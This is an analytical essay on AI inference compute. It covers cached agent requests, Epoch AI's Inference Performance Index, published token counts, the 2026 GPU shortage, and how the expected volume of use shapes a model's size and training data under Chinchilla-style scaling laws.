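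The estimate for long requests has its own weakness, because Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange in which the rack reads all 128,000 tokens from scratch. An agent calls the model repeatedly with nearly the same text, and the system can keep the KV cache between calls. SemiAnalysis has since added AgentX, a benchmark that replays real coding sessions. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that over 95% of the input in these sessions can come from the cache. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request has about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Epoch AI's longest setting is therefore about the right length.

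If 95% of the 128,000 tokens were in the cache, prefill would process only 6,400. Those tokens would still attend to the whole text, but the time needed for prefill arithmetic would fall from about 68 milliseconds per user to 6. Reading the cache during decode, at almost 8 milliseconds, would then take about as long as all the arithmetic. Before accounting for losses, the racks could produce five to eight times as many output tokens for agents as in the single-exchange calculation.

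The gain depends on having somewhere to store the caches. Each one takes 4.5 gigabytes at this length, and the chips' own memory fills up quickly if it must also hold the caches of agents that are waiting for a program to finish. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius with 512 coding sessions on eight B300 chips. With only the chips' memory, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier computation. Adding a shared store of flash memory raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold.

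### The Inference Performance Index

Comparing chips raises the same problem as estimating total output. Researchers usually use FLOP/s to convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. This works well enough if arithmetic is the limit. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an alternative, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

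The index models how much agentic work each type of chip can do on a fixed workload, measured in GB300 equivalents. The comparison has to separate three quantities, which Nexithon Technologies distinguishes: the number of requests a chip serves at once, the speed each user gets, and the total tokens per second per chip. A chip can reach a high total by serving each user slowly.

By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100. Its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high, so comparing the chips by FLOP/s understates its advantage tenfold. The GB300 also has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory, and it can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't, but no single specification explains the difference.

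Much of the advantage comes from connecting 72 chips closely enough to share one copy of the model. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 of the 640 gigabytes of memory in a standard server with eight H100s. The remaining 140 gigabytes hold the caches of about 30 users with 128,000 tokens each, or roughly four users per chip. A GB300 rack has 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 4,500 such users after loading the weights, or 62 per chip. With more users per chip, the rack can generate tokens for more answers each time it reads the weights.

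Two chips in the index, the B300 and the GB300, allow a cleaner test of this explanation. They use the same silicon, but the B300 usually comes in servers of eight, and Li's model gives the GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the B300's capacity per chip. Their costs also differ. On AgentX sessions with the large open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 70 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.04 per million tokens for the B300 and $0.01 for the GB300 rack. These are rounded figures for one speed, and most of the tokens come from the cache, but a fourfold difference between chips with the same silicon is hard to explain by arithmetic speed.

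The factor of 25 is a modelled result, and measured ratios vary widely around it. Wccftech reports a benchmark of how many coding agents a system can support, with 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the ratio to an H100 should be higher still. Nvidia reports that the GB300 produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times as many for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. These figures are Nvidia's best cases, but they fit the memory explanation, because a larger model leaves less memory for users on a small server. For a small model that fits easily on one chip, the GB300's advantage should be much closer to the ratio of the chips' FLOP/s or bandwidth.

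### Capacity is growing faster than computing speed

Li calculated the 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity in one year by combining the index with data on chip sales. Agentic capacity grew faster than 8-bit computing speed, which grew 2.6-fold, because the mix of chips is changing. Suppose a company owns 90 H100s and 10 GB300s and buys 20 more GB300s. Measured by FLOP/s, a GB300 equals 2.5 H100s, so the company's total rises from 115 to 165 H100 equivalents, or by 43%. On the index, a GB300 equals 25 H100s, so the total rises from 340 to 840, or about 2.5-fold.

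In May, Epoch AI had estimated that growth would be slower. It put annual growth at 3.4-fold for computing capacity and 4.1-fold for memory bandwidth, and concluded that token output for a fixed model would grow about 3.4-fold a year, whatever the length of the requests. The figure for computing capacity now looks too high. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but this period includes the boom of 2023. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the capacity that chip makers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at about the same rate.

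The May figure for agentic capacity was too low because the calculation tracked total FLOP/s and bandwidth, which left out most of the gain from connecting more chips. Part of this gain will happen only once, because replacing the remaining small servers adds little when most of the world's chips are already in large racks. After that, capacity will grow faster than FLOP/s only if new generations of chips bring similar improvements. Vera Rubin may bring such an improvement. Nvidia reports up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on AgentX, though at 160 tokens per second per user, a speed at which older systems can serve few users at once.

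Estimates of inference compute based on FLOP/s alone become less accurate over time. If the workload stays the same, producing 4.6 times as many tokens takes 4.6 times as many operations, but the chips' peak 8-bit FLOP/s is only 2.6 times as high. Achievable utilisation, measured against that peak, must therefore have risen by a factor of about 1.8 in one year. If these rates held for two years, an estimate that kept utilisation constant would understate possible inference compute by a factor of about three.

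The estimate also leaves out the 60% of computing speed that wasn't in GB200 or GB300 chips. That share includes older Nvidia chips, which score poorly on the index for agentic work, but also Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that the newest of these match or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens, so scaling up the estimate by FLOP/s could make it too high or too low.

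### What remains unknown for closed models

Most of the inputs above come from Kimi K2.6's public design. Epoch AI had to infer the rough size of the leading closed models from their prices. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guessed that half of OpenAI's price was margin and that Moonshot sold close to cost. On those assumptions, a GPT-5.5 token costs about 3.75 times as much to produce, and the same racks could produce about 5 billion tokens per second for short requests instead of 20 billion. If OpenAI had no margin, the figure would be 2.7 billion, and with a 75% margin it would be over 10 billion.

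Kimi K2.6 has also become less representative since May. It scored 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, 8 points below GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November. It isn't public whether the newer models are larger or are better trained at a similar size.

Even if we knew the number of active parameters, the number of tokens would still depend on how the model stores its KV cache and weights. If Kimi K2.6 kept full keys and values for all 64 heads, its cache would be about 28 times as large, and reading it during decode would take 15 milliseconds per user instead of 0.5, even for a short request. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 4 would double the time to read them and halve the speed of the arithmetic. Neither change would affect an estimate based on 2N. Developers of closed models also don't publish how many of a draft model's guesses their models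 accept, how many users share a rack, or how much of each prompt comes from a cache.

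## How many tokens users and agents ask for

Desislavov and colleagues could not measure how often people run AI models, so they assumed one inference per person per second. Since 2024, several companies have published counts of the tokens they process.

Google's series of token counts is the longest. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), a speech by Google's chief executive, gives monthly totals across all Google products for three successive years, and The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* adds two more from 2025. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (Rijo, 2026) reports the latest count for Google's APIs, through which other companies' software calls its models. Epoch AI cites a whole-market estimate from Exponential View, a research newsletter. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers the requests that OpenRouter passes on to other companies'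 models. a16z's *State of AI*, an earlier study of the same traffic, also gives a figure for OpenAI's API.

| Date | Source of the tokens | Published count | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google, all products | 9.7 trillion a month | 3.7 million |
| May 2025 | Google, all products | 480 trillion a month | 180 million |
| June 2025 | Google, all products | 980 trillion a month | 370 million |
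| Later in 2025 | Google, all products | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 490 million |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's API | 8.6 trillion a day | 100 million |
| Early December 2025 | OpenRouter | 5.4 trillion a week | 9 million |
| By May 2026 | All providers (Exponential View) | 40 quadrillion a quarter | 5.1 billion |
| May 2026 | Google, all products | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 1.2 billion |
| October 2026 | Google's APIs | 32 billion a minute | 530 million |
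| Late November 2026 | OpenRouter | 250 trillion a week | 410 million |

Google accounts for about a quarter of Exponential View's total, which is an estimate meant to cover everyone. Revenue gives only a rough check on that total, because Google gives many of its tokens away in Search. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* quotes the newsletter's figure of $30 billion for what customers paid for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. If the token count is for about the same period, customers paid $0.75 per million tokens, close to the $0.82 to $1.00 that OpenRouter's customers were paying in early January.

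OpenRouter's traffic was about 0.2% of Exponential View's total in December 2025. Its traffic in late November 2026 would be 8% of that total, but the market has grown since the spring, so the true share is lower. Its customers also differ from the wider market because they can easily switch to a cheaper model. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, handled 78% of its tokens by late November, up from 31% a year earlier.

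OpenRouter can show better than the other sources whether people or agents send the tokens. It scores every API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, on seven signals, such as how often it uses tools and how quickly one request follows another. Keys with high scores count as agentic, those with low scores as human, and the rest as mixed. Agentic keys sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, overtaking human keys in early February 2026. The labels describe behaviour, so a person may be closely supervising an "agentic" key.

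Agents made 21% of the requests in November, but their share of tokens was much larger because an agent usually sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. In October, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation and 86,200 tokens per request, compared with 6 turns and about 3,500 tokens for human keys. Input made up 99% of the agents' tokens.

### From tokens to operations

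The Decoder objected that Google's total reflects computing effort more than actual use. It is a poor measure of computing effort too.

Counting input and output tokens together hardly affects an estimate of FLOP, but it greatly affects an estimate of chip time. Caching affects both estimates, because the token count includes tokens that the system reads from the KV cache instead of processing again. OpenRouter's prices reflect these differences. It charges nearly 8 times as much for an uncached input token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for an output token as for a cached input token.

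If 95% of the average agentic request's input comes from the cache, the upper figure from the coding sessions in SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark, the model processes about 4,300 new input tokens and writes about 860, or 5,100 in all. That is 1.5 times as many as for the average human request, assuming none of the human request is cached, although the agentic request has 24 times as many tokens when cached ones are included. For a model with Kimi K2.6's dimensions, attention to the cached text raises the agentic request's compute to roughly six to eight times that of the human request.

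Model size is the other unknown, since the same token total can include both a short summary above Google's search results and a day of work by a coding agent.

For a first estimate of the world's inference compute, assume that every token in Exponential View's total passes through a model with 32 billion active parameters, the size of Kimi K2.6:

5 × 10⁹ tokens per second × 2 × 32 × 10⁹ FLOP = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

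Over a year of 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, this comes to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

How does that compare with training? The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their training compute. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that Google had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4, but gave no size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. A hypothetical run has to serve instead. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre has the computing speed of about 300,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation for 90 days, it would perform

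300,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The first estimate of inference is about 15 times that. But it covers every provider and every model, so a typical developer doesn't necessarily use 15 times as much compute to run a model as to train it.

The estimate falls if agents send half of all tokens, as they did on OpenRouter in February, and 95% of their input is cached. It also falls if the average model is smaller, with 8 billion active parameters. The last row of the table raises the estimate by assuming 120 billion active parameters, the number implied by Epoch AI's guess about the cost of a GPT-5.5 token if cost rises in proportion to active parameters.

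| Assumptions | FLOP per year | Multiple of the hypothetical training run |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion active parameters, no caching | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 15 |
| 32 billion, half the tokens from agents with caching | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 |
| 8 billion, same caching | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2 |
| 120 billion, same caching | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 29 |

Varying only the model size changes the result 15-fold, far more than caching does. Counting attention to the cached text would raise the figure in the second row to about 7 × 10²⁷.

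The available hardware doesn't narrow the range much. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. Their combined peak is 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s, and the first estimate would use 2% of it. Companies also use these chips to train models and select advertisements, and decode leaves much of the peak unused, but the hardware could still support a figure several times higher.

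### Demand growing faster than supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, based on Google's and Exponential View's totals, while supply for a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year. It concluded that a shortage of compute was likely near, "if not already here".

At the time, total use was well below what the chips could deliver. Assuming eight input tokens per output token, Exponential View's total corresponds to about 560 million output tokens per second. Epoch AI estimated that the newest Nvidia chips could produce 20 billion per second. Even if every request had 128 input tokens per output token, the chips could have handled about 13 times that total. The case for a shortage therefore depends on growth in use and on how much of the hardware is free to serve users.

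The tenfold figure is less certain than the supply figure. Google's total rose 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and 6.7-fold in the year after (Pichai rounds this to seven). Much of the second rise came at the start, when the total doubled between May and June 2025. From June 2025 to May 2026 it grew 3.3-fold, or about 3.6-fold a year, barely faster than supply grew.

A deeper problem with using these counts to measure demand is that they include only the tokens companies served. Hardware limits how many tokens companies can serve, so in a shortage the counts would grow only as fast as supply and would leave out unmet demand. When tokens served grow faster than capacity for a fixed model, providers must be using idle chips, smaller models or more caching.

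Epoch AI's other approach avoids this problem by starting from the heaviest users, software engineers. According to press reports, Apple lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Assuming 25 input tokens per output token, with 80% of the input at cached prices, this buys about 5 million output tokens a day from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which at the same ratio is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which makes 14 million people. If all of them used it as heavily,

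14 million × 1 million to 25 million tokens a day ≈ 160 million to 4 billion output tokens per second.

The chips could produce 6 billion tokens per second for requests with 25,000 input tokens, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. So demand at the upper end of the range would exceed the chips' capacity only if the requests were long, and caching between an agent's calls would close much of that gap.

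The upper end is also hard to believe as a forecast of purchases, because it uses a spending limit for some engineers at one rich company as the average for 14 million people. They would spend $4.2 billion a day, or more than $250 billion in a quarter of 60 working days, while all customers together paid $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter. The Meta figure is a better guide because it is an average of real use, though Meta is itself an AI developer.

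Epoch AI acknowledges most of the weaknesses. It doesn't know how large the models are, whether small or large ones account for the growth, or how quickly requests are getting longer. Prices also changed over the period, which affects demand. More efficient models raise compute use by making new uses worthwhile, but also lower it by letting small models replace large ones.

### The shortage in 2026

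Compute was already short when Epoch AI made its forecast. In April, The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported frequent outages at Anthropic and a rise of nearly 50% in GPU prices. For *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s. It found that half had sold out and that customers had booked all new capacity until August or September. Anthropic also moved business customers from flat fees towards payment per token in April, and it gave the shortage as a reason, according to BCG's *Understanding the new economics of AI compute markets*.

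Customers can face a shortage of AI compute even when the world total is large, because the companies serving them have only some of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, much faster than anyone can build data centres.

The shortage continued into the second half of the year. In July, Pichai told investors that "we continue to be supply constrained". In September, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Chips normally lose value as they age, and the H100 came out in 2022, but the report attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough newer chips. The B200, one of those newer chips, rented for $6.75 an hour at the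 time. By 28 November its price was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Part of that 41% increase may come from the change of source, since measures of H100 rents can differ widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price was $3.53, 29% above the $2.74 index of actual transactions. The transaction price was also below September's $3.28, so it isn't clear that rents kept rising through the autumn. But they did not collapse, as they would have if supply had caught up.

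Epoch AI also predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. The evidence for a price rise is weak. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November. This average mixes all models and includes cached tokens, so it could fall even if the leading models became more expensive. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending but about 22% of tokens, so their tokens cost roughly ten times as much as those of open-weight models.

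The move to smaller models is easier to see. OpenRouter's customers shifted most of their tokens to cheaper open-weight models, and from 9 October Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, withdrawing the larger Flash and Pro. Google gave no reason, and saving money or a lack of chips would explain the change equally well. Google's API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in a year, from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That is less than half the tenfold growth Epoch AI assumed for demand, but traffic would understate demand if Google lacked the chips to serve all of it.

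## Choosing a model's size when heavy use is expected

Developers choose a model's size before training it, so they can influence how much compute each token takes, even though they can't control how many tokens people will ask for. The number of parameters, N, appears in both the training formula, 6ND, and the inference formula, 2N per token. A smaller model takes less compute to run, but it must be trained on more text to perform as well as a larger one.

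### The Chinchilla ratio

Until 2022, developers used larger compute budgets mainly to train larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Most large models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded instead that as the compute budget increases, the best number of parameters N and the best number of training tokens D grow at about the same rate. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each. Loss was lowest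 at an intermediate size, because the budget didn't cover enough training text for larger models, and smaller models couldn't make full use of the text they were trained on. Their main estimates come to 20 to 22 training tokens per parameter for models of any size.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compares two models trained with about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while the older Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla uses a quarter of the compute per token, yet it scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

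The ratio of 20 also links inference compute to training compute. With D = 20N,

training compute C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120),

and inference takes 2N = 2√(C/120) ≈ 0.18√C per token. For Chinchilla, C is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the formula gives 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which is 2N.

Under Epoch AI's rule, one inference takes about the square root of the training compute. A more exact estimate for one token multiplies that square root by 0.82/√r, where r is the number of training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, which gives a factor of 0.62, so the simple rule worked fairly well for a single token in models of that time. At 500 tokens per parameter, the factor is about 0.04, and the simple rule's estimate for one token is about 27 times too high.

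### Adding the compute for use

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, and it ignores what happens after training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, changed the problem. They fix the loss, so that all candidate models are equally good by that measure, and look for the N and D that minimise

6ND + 2NS,

where S is the number of tokens the model will process in use, input and output together.

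At the Chinchilla optimum, making the model 1% smaller takes about 1% more training data for the same loss. Training compute therefore hardly changes, while inference compute falls by 1%, so even light use favours a slightly smaller model. Each further cut needs a larger increase in data, because the data has to offset a growing loss from the model's small size. Total compute is lowest when a further 1% cut in size would take (1 + S/(3D))% more data, where S is the number of tokens processed in use and D is the number of training tokens. If a model processes three times as many tokens in use as in training, the developer should keep shrinking it until a 1% cut needs 2% more data.

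Sardana and colleagues consider a 13-billion-parameter model that will process 2 trillion tokens. Replacing it with a 7-billion-parameter model that has the same loss reduces total compute by 17%. For a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens, the best replacement has 13.6 billion parameters and reduces total compute by 28%.

The savings are larger in money than in compute, because writing tokens uses chips less efficiently than training does. For a model that matches the quality of a 70-billion-parameter one and processes 10 trillion tokens in use, total compute is lowest with 41.6 billion parameters, which saves 12%. Total cost is lowest with only 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, which saves 54%. This assumes 50% utilisation in training and reading but 1% in writing. Epoch AI assumed 10% for GPT-4o, so a well-run service should save less.

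### Does very long training keep working?

Hoffmann and colleagues had few runs above 100 tokens per parameter, so it wasn't clear that their formula held for the long training that heavy use calls for. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Across that range, the loss kept falling and average scores on a set of language tasks kept improving. However, only the smallest model size went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The 2.5-billion-parameter size stopped at 500, and the 6-billion-parameter size was trained only at 20.

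When fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, the loss formula overestimated the benefit of longer training. Even with all the runs included, no fit closely matched the longest runs of the smallest model. *Skaling* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula extrapolates poorly to more data, with more than twice the error of a rival formula on the same set of training runs. Calculations with the Chinchilla formula are therefore likely to overestimate how much the smallest models gain from long training.

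### Halving a 70-billion-parameter model

The formula expresses loss as a floor that no model can beat, plus one term for limited size and one for limited data. Its constants matter a great deal here. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and found that the published constants fit them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts the paper's other two methods. The refitted formula is

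loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

and its optimum is close to 20 tokens per parameter.

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Halving N raises the size term to 0.1037, so the data term has to fall to 0.0530, which takes 3.65 trillion tokens. Training compute rises from 5.88 × 10²³ to 7.66 × 10²³ FLOP, or by 30%. Each token in use now takes 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP less, so the smaller model comes out ahead after

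1.78 × 10²³ ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.5 trillion tokens.

OpenAI's API processed 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. A model handling all of that traffic would have reached break-even in about seven hours, though cached tokens would lengthen this because they save far less compute. Break-even comes sooner when measured in chip time. If utilisation is 30% in training and 10% in use, each operation in use takes three times as much chip time as one in training, so the model reaches break-even after 0.85 trillion tokens.

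The table extends the calculation to other sizes with the same loss. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP, and the last three columns add training to use:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total at 1 trillion tokens served | At 10 trillion | At 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 146 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 6.2 | **7.2** | 16.2 | 106 |
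| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | **14.7** | 78 |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 11.7 | 12.2 | 16.7 | **62** |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 30.8 | 31.2 | 34.3 | 66 |

The best size falls slowly as use grows. A hundredfold increase in use only halves it, from 50 to 25 billion parameters. The second halving of the original model, to 17.5 billion, takes eight times as much data as the first. A third halving is impossible, because below about 10.7 billion parameters the loss floor and the size term add up to more than the target loss. Epoch AI illustrated overtraining with a tenfold cut in inference compute for a hundredfold increase in training compute. Under the refitted formula, no amount of data would make that cut possible at Chinchilla's loss.

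The result depends heavily on the refit. With the constants from the Chinchilla paper, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only 2.6 trillion tokens, and its training compute would be 8% lower than the larger model's, so there would be no extra training compute to offset with savings during use. Sardana and colleagues used nearly the same constants, so the models they start from already have more than 20 tokens per parameter (44 for the 13-billion-parameter model), and their percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

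### What developers did

Developers of open models now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, Sardana and colleagues (for the smallest Llama model), and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The ratios are recalculated from the parameter and token counts.

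| Model | Year | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
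| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 17 billion | 400 billion | 22 trillion | 1,290 | 55 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 22 billion | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 1,640 | 153 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 30.5 trillion | 953 | 31 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 billion | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 713 | 38 |
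| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 |

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 and had reached about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Growth among the largest models appears to have slowed since then. DeepSeek's ratio rose from 400 for V3 to 673 for V4-Pro, well over a year later, and GLM-5's ratio is no higher than the 719 of its predecessor, GLM-4.5. Kimi K2.5 has double the ratio of K2, but its developer, Moonshot, achieved this by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.

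The newest models are also getting larger again. According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2.5. To match K2.5's ratio of training tokens to active parameters, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on 99 trillion tokens.

Small models can also have high ratios of training tokens to parameters because a developer who has collected trillions of tokens for a large model can train the small ones on the same data with little extra compute. Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens for every size of Qwen3. The smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters, so it was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. That is six times the highest ratio Sardana and colleagues tested, but the 6ND estimate for its training compute is less than 3% of that for the 235-billion-parameter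 model.

### Mixtures of experts and distillation

Per total parameter, DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro are almost exactly at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, and Kimi K2 is below it. Whether these models are overtrained depends on which parameters are counted. The Chinchilla ratio comes from dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights, so it doesn't determine whether to count total or active parameters in a mixture of experts. A high ratio per active parameter reflects both how few of its weights such a model uses for each token and how long its developer trained it.

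DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with the same training compute and 20 tokens per parameter would have about 284 billion parameters, so it would use nearly six times as much compute per token as V4-Pro, not counting attention. However, V4-Pro still has to store all 1.6 trillion weights, which makes it expensive to serve to only a few users at a time.

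Epoch AI notes that distillation also moves compute from use to training. A small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", which give it more information per token than plain text does. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters processes every token in the training data of a student with 8 billion. This takes 2 × 400 billion FLOP per token for the teacher and 6 × 8 billion for the student, or 848 billion in total. Each token that the student later serves instead of the teacher saves 2 × 392 billion FLOP, or 784 billion. The savings therefore equal the training compute once the student has served about 8% more tokens than it was trained on. This assumes that the teacher already exists and that the student is good enough to replace it.

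DeepSeek uses distillation for a slightly different purpose, which is to combine several models into one. It trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to match their output probabilities on answers that the single model writes itself. This gives users the specialists' skills with the inference compute of a single model.

### Equal loss and equal ability

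Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss can differ on the tasks people care about. Sardana and colleagues found that loss closely predicted a model's average score across their tasks. But all their models scored near chance on tasks such as arithmetic and logic, so the experiments can't show whether long training makes up for small size on those tasks.

Whether a smaller model can replace a larger one seems to depend on the task, judging by DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro. Flash uses about a quarter of Pro's compute per token. It does worse on the hardest agent tasks and on tests of factual knowledge, the latter of which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size. On reasoning tasks, it gets comparable results when allowed longer chains of thought, but the extra tokens use up part of the compute saved. The comparison is imperfect because Flash was trained with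 only about a quarter as much compute, and the two models haven't been shown to have the same loss.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, may also be harder with small, heavily trained models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) found this for overtrained models in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, but the difficulty wasn't large enough to reverse their recommendation to overtrain when a model will make many attempts at each problem. However, all their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

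### Running out of text

Both the Chinchilla paper and Sardana and colleagues assume that developers have as much fresh text as they need. Under the refitted formula, a model half the compute-optimal size needs about two and a half times as much data to reach the same loss, at any scale. The Chinchilla paper recommends about 21 trillion tokens for a dense model with a trillion parameters, so a model half that size would need more than 50 trillion. The highest count in the *synthetic pretraining tracker* is 40 trillion, for Llama 4 Scout. The largest models therefore have the least room for overtraining, even though halving them would save the most compute per token.

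Developers who run short of text can generate more with other models or repeat what they have. The US company Arcee included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text in the data for its model Trinity Large, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens in all. Repeating text helps less as a model starts to memorise it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for this effect to the loss formula. The term grows with the number of parameters and falls with the number of different tokens. If that form holds for large models, repetition harms small models less, which favours overtraining when text is scarce.

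### Guessing demand in advance

A developer has to choose N and D before anyone has used the model. Sardana and colleagues assume that the developer can predict how much the model will be used, and that this amount doesn't depend on the model's size. But a smaller model is usually faster and cheaper, so it may attract more use than a larger one of the same quality.

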